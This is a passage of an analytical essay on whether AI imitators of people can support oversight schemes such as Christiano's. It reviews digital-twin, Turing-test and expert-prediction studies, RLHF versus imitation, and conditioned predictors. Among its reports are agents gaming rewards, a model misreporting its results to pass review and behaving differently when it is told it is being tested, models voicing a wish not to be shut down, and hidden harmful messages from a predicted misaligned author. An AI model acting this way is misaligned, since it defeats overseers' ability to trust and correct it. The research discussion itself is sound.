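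A twin can also be accurate without having learned anything about the individual. Suppose 70 people in 100 answer 4 on a seven-point scale and the other 30 answer 7. A twin that answers 4 for everyone is right 70% of the time. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) uses a design that would expose this problem. Participants repeat 17 tasks, 16 of them classic tests of biases in judgment, and a model attempts the same tasks from a written profile of each person. Besides accuracy, the researchers measure whether the twins' answers vary from person to person as the real answers do, and whether each twin reproduces its person's pattern across questions. They also test whether the errors depend on what the person answered. In the example, the twin is correct for the people who answer 4 and three points too low for those who answer 7. An overseer's objection is usually the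 rare answer, so this kind of error would hurt Christiano's designs most.

The twin in *Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) resembles the imitators that ask for help. It answered survey questions for a crowd worker when it was more than 75% confident, and otherwise left them to the worker while recording its own prediction. Over 3,784 responses, it was off by an average of 1.22 points on a seven-point scale. It was off by 0.97 on the 1,933 that it answered itself and by about 1.48 on the rest, so its confidence was informative, and it answered about half the questions for the workers. The researchers called this a high degree of accuracy, which seems generous, because somebody who always chose the midpoint would be off by 1.71 if people's answers were spread evenly over the scale.

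### Experiments and conversations

Training on people's choices can improve predictions of them. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Marcel Binz and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 70 billion parameters on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, which contained more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people. In nearly all of the experiments, the fine-tuned model, Centaur, predicted new participants' choices better than the specialised models psychologists had built.

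Jeffrey Bowers and other critics then gave Centaur a memory test. It recalled up to 256 digits, whereas people usually manage about seven. Centaur matched people closely on average in experiments like those in its training data, yet in this test it did something no participant could do. This is harmless in a memory test, but it shows that a model can predict people well without sharing their limits.

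Conversation tests are another way to measure how well a model imitates people, and they are closer to the use of a judge in Christiano's block-stacking example. In Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen's *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), judges chatted for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time, then decided which was the person. They picked GPT-4.5 as the person 73% of the time when it was told to adopt a humanlike persona, and 36% of the time when it wasn't.

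The model fooled judges 73% of the time, but a perfect imitation would score 50%. The judges took the model for the human more often than they did the real person, so there was some difference between the two that a better judge could have used. A judge who reversed their verdicts would have been right 73% of the time. A five-minute chat is also little evidence of what the model would do with a bank account. Yudkowsky had this gap between fooling people and matching a person exactly in mind when he distinguished an exact copy of Christiano from one that people couldn't tell apart from him.

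### Predicting expert judgment

Survey answers are quick reactions, but Christiano's designs depend on predicting what a knowledgeable person would conclude after thinking a question over. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this kind of prediction in *TASTE*, a paper from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They measured how well models predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers.

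They built the test in several steps:

1. A Claude model wrote 135 proposals in response to 45 research questions.
2. Ten safety researchers, with between six months and four years of experience, scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal.
3. The researchers discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals where one researcher was strongly confident about both and scored them at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs.

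Baig and colleagues estimated human performance from the scores of the two researchers who had assessed the same proposal but hadn't discussed it with the person whose preference set the label. These scores agreed with the labels 77% of the time. They agreed 83% of the time on the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals.

The models scored between about 41% and 60%. The best was Anthropic's Fable 5, which scored 48% when it reasoned briefly and 60% at maximum effort. Random guessing on 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% 19 times in 20, so the best result is only narrowly distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

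Some of the errors have a recognisable cause. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to whether a proposal answered the research question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about four of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points. An AI with this bias that predicted Hugh's approval would favour plans that did what he literally asked for over plans he would think were good.

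Christiano would have given the model examples of the overseer's past judgments, and Baig and colleagues tried a small version of this. GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 48% with only the scoring instructions to 54% when examples were added, but Claude Opus 5 fell from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations suggested that they often used the examples to work out which techniques a particular researcher liked. This is a crude form of imitation because it copies the person's habits without the reasons for them. Showing a model some examples is also a much weaker method than training it on thousands.

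These results fit poorly with Christiano's expectation that predictors would be good enough for counterfactual oversight by the time AI reached broadly human level. In 2026, models could do long and difficult technical work, but on this task they fell well short of the agreement between researchers.

The human baseline has a weakness, though. A reader of the LessWrong version of *TASTE* pointed out that the researchers could discuss the proposals and the models could not. One of the researchers behind the test agreed that it would be fairer to compare the models with pairs of researchers after discussion. Researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before discussion. Christiano's proposed test used a person deciding on the spot as the baseline, and the models might do much better by that comparison.

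It is also unclear whether the judgments being predicted were well considered. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, which another reader thought was too little to form a considered opinion. Agreement rose from 53% to 68% after discussion when only judgments held with strong confidence were counted, and it stayed near chance at the other confidence levels. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the text. If two careful people often reach opposite conclusions, a model of Hugh has to learn Hugh's own opinions, because general expert opinion won't determine what he would say.

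*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested how well language models could predict the work of a whole research community. Six models read the literature up to 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four fields, and the researchers compared these with the papers people published in 2026. The proposals often shared tasks and methods with the human papers, but rarely concrete approaches. In blind reviews, experts rated the proposals below the human papers, with the largest gap in expected success. The proposals least like any human paper did worst. This suggests that when the models departed from what people would do, they mostly produced weaker ideas rather than good ones that people had overlooked.

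### What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning can move a model a long way from the people it learned to imitate. Developers often choose the new model Q to maximise

E[ r(a) ] − β · D(Q ‖ Q₀),

where r(a) is the reward for answer a, Q₀ is the model before reinforcement learning, and β sets how much the developers penalise departures from it. The best possible Q gives each answer a probability proportional to

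Q₀(a) · exp( r(a) / β ).

In the transit example from the discussion of amplification, the sound plan gets a reward of 0.6 and the disastrous plan with the persuasive justification gets 0.9. If the imitator proposes the disastrous plan once in 1,000 times and the sound one otherwise, then with β at 0.1 the trained model proposes the disastrous plan about 2% of the time. With β at 0.05 it does so 29% of the time, and with β at 0.02 almost always, so training on the reward can turn a rare flaw in the imitator into the model's main behaviour.

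Christiano helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and he doesn't regard it as clearly worse than imitation. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a 2023 post, he says he worked on it as a step towards iterated amplification and similar methods, which also have to learn from expensive human judgments. Before 2017, most machine learning researchers he talked to thought learning from such judgments was impractical. He had hoped to have a first amplification prototype with language models around the end of 2018, and later judged his schedule about 2.5 times too optimistic.

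The post considers the claim that RLHF is less safe than imitation. Christiano thought this was probably false for equally useful models, though he called the question complicated and said he was uncertain. He suspected that the differences were small and that only experiments could measure them. Comparing equally useful models matters because a pure imitator may be safer only because it is less capable. If developers compensate with a larger model or a cleverer prompt, it may lose that safety advantage.

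One commenter disagreed, arguing that a base model's outputs are fairly safe because they are samples from something like the real world, and that RLHF distorts that picture of the world in ways that are hard to predict. Christiano replied in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that nearly all the differences the commenter described already appear with supervised fine-tuning. He didn't see what safety property a model loses when it predicts people demonstrating a task in a laboratory instead of people writing web pages. He thought it far more dangerous to ask a base model to continue a text by a future superintelligence, or to predict which action would lead to some result.

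Christiano accepted that imitation has one simple advantage. An imitator won't deliberately do anything the person it copies wouldn't, while a model trained on reward may find creative and harmful ways to earn it. His main worry was an AI that disempowers humanity because that earns a high reward, or one that performs well in training only to serve another goal. He hadn't seen a careful argument that RLHF makes the second problem more likely than imitation does.

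Another participant described a difference that wouldn't appear in the outputs. Suppose developers have a probe, a tool that reads a model's internal activity and estimates whether it is being truthful. They reward one model for satisfying the probe, then train a second to copy the first model's answers. Both give the same answers, but the first has also learned to produce internal activity that the probe rates as truthful. The second wasn't rewarded for this, so the probe may be more reliable on it.

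### Separating the two kinds of training

OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 with supervised learning, and text-davinci-003 with reinforcement learning against a model of human preferences. In the discussion of his post, Christiano said he had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between the two. He also thought that ChatGPT would have had a very similar effect if OpenAI had trained it on good example conversations. A critic replied that such examples would have been much harder to produce and would have given OpenAI less control over what the chatbot said.

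This comparison can't settle much. Commenters pointed out that the newer model might also have had different training data or other improvements. The older model also wasn't a pure imitator of people, because it had learned from the model outputs that reviewers rated highest. Suppose reviewers keep the best of every ten answers, and one answer in 100 is a persuasive falsehood that always wins. These falsehoods then make up almost 10% of the examples, and a model that imitates the examples perfectly produces them almost ten times as often as the original model did.

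*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), by Robert Kirk and colleagues, gives a cleaner comparison of supervised fine-tuning and RLHF because it applies both to the same base models. The RLHF models performed better on inputs unlike those in training, but their answers were much less varied. Since people's answers vary, this makes the models less faithful imitations of people. But the study measured the quality and variety of answers, and differences in these don't establish which method is more dangerous.

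Ethan Perez and colleagues studied more worrying behaviour in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They compared models with different amounts of RLHF, including none, and found that more RLHF could strengthen a model's stated wish not to be shut down. Large models without RLHF expressed similar wishes. Imitation could explain much of this, because human writing contains many characters who want to stay alive. Christiano didn't think such statements were reasonable evidence that RLHF produces deceptive models. Neither experiment compares the risk of catastrophe from equally useful models, which was the comparison he cared about.

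MONA, which combines a short horizon with an overseer's approval, shows that the danger reinforcement learning adds to an imitator also depends on the form of the reward.

### Agents that cheat

By 2026, reward hacking was common in agents that carry out long tasks, though its frequency varied greatly by model. These agents were first trained to predict human text, and that training evidently doesn't prevent reward hacking.

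*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a test with a honeypot, a task that contains a tempting shortcut. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

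On a wider set of tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for the next most honest model. At first peralice thought the automatic graders had flagged it by mistake, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported its work, giving numbers slightly different from those in its code. An overseer who trusted the model's account would have approved the work. peralice did this research in a couple of days, called it very tentative, and later replaced a more alarming title after a reader's comment.

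Christiano worried about this failure in 2014, when he described a program that behaves well only in tests, and the result supports his case for using a coin to choose which real decisions to check. But the experiment doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused the cheating, because it didn't include a version of Fable 5.2 that had learned only by imitation. People cheat too, so even a faithful copy of them would sometimes cheat.

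### Conditioning a predictor

One response is to keep the predictor and choose carefully what it predicts. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Evan Hubinger, Adam Jermyn and colleagues, sets out this approach. It treats a language model as a general predictor of the world that gets its information from text. A prompt is then evidence about which text the model is predicting. To get help with alignment, for instance, a user could prompt the model with the beginning of a paper by a good researcher and let it predict the rest. Prompting adds no reward, so it creates no new pressure on the model to search for whatever scores well.

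The main danger they discuss is that the model may correctly predict that the author is another AI. Suppose it believes that misaligned AI systems write 1% of future papers. For an ordinary paper, which people and AI are equally likely to produce, the chance of a misaligned author stays at 1%. Now suppose the user asks for a proof so brilliant that it would appear in one in 10,000 human papers and one in ten of the misaligned AI's papers. The chance of a misaligned author is then

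(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 91%.

The model works as intended when it imitates that author, even if this means reproducing a harmful message the author would hide in the proof. This problem gets worse as the user asks for more, and harder to avoid as AI writes more of the text that people read and that developers train on.

Hubinger and colleagues suggested using prompts that make the predicted text likely to have a human author, and requesting only what people could plausibly have written. They also worried about self-fulfilling predictions and about hypotheses in which somebody is simulating the predictor, a concern close to Christiano's argument about the universal prior. They still considered careful conditioning the safest known way to get work at or slightly above human level from language models. They expected the goal of prediction to be easier to instil than others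 because it is simple, though the dispute about planners inside predictors applies to it too.

Christiano was less enthusiastic about this strategy. In his 2023 comments he argued that prompting a model towards useful results can bring back almost all the difficulties of training it towards them. As in the example of the proof, a user who asks for the text that would follow a great success is selecting for success, much as training with a reward does, and has less control over how the model achieves it. Amplification avoids part of this problem because it builds difficult answers out of steps that a known person could take.

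### Explaining people instead of imitating them

Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues reject imitation as the basis of a safe system in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that a system trained to copy or please people may acquire their tendencies to pursue goals, protect themselves and sometimes deceive each other, and then become more capable than any person. Cohen also argues that imitation learning probably would not cause human extinction. The two views are compatible, since an AI can be unlikely to kill everyone and still be a bad foundation for much more powerful systems.

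The proposed "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions about it but not act in it. One of its two main parts generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to work out the probability of an answer. If a salesman writes that a bridge is safe, a model trained to imitate people learns to write such sentences. Scientist AI should instead generate possible explanations for why he wrote it. The bridge may be safe, or he may be mistaken or want to sell it, and each explanation implies something different about the bridge.

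The system should keep several theories when the data don't show which is correct. Suppose three theories have weights of 50%, 40% and 10%, and the chance that a planned action causes serious harm is 0.1% under each of the first two and 20% under the third. The overall chance is then about 2.1%, although the action is nearly safe under the two leading theories. Bengio and colleagues suggest using such estimates as a guardrail that blocks another AI's action when the predicted harm is too high. Christiano's approval-directed agent would instead consider whether Hugh would object, which, unlike the chance of harm, depends on what Hugh would notice and understand.

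This removes the need to copy anyone's flaws, but it also gives up what attracted Christiano to predicting people, which is that an accurate model of Hugh includes his values, even ones he couldn't put into words. With a guardrail, somebody has to decide what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable. A person or another AI also has to choose the actions that turn its answers into useful work. If another AI does this, it still has to be competitive, and safe enough for the guardrail to contain. Scientist AI also has to assign a weight to each theory before the data come in, which was the weak point of Christiano's 2012 definition of a person too.
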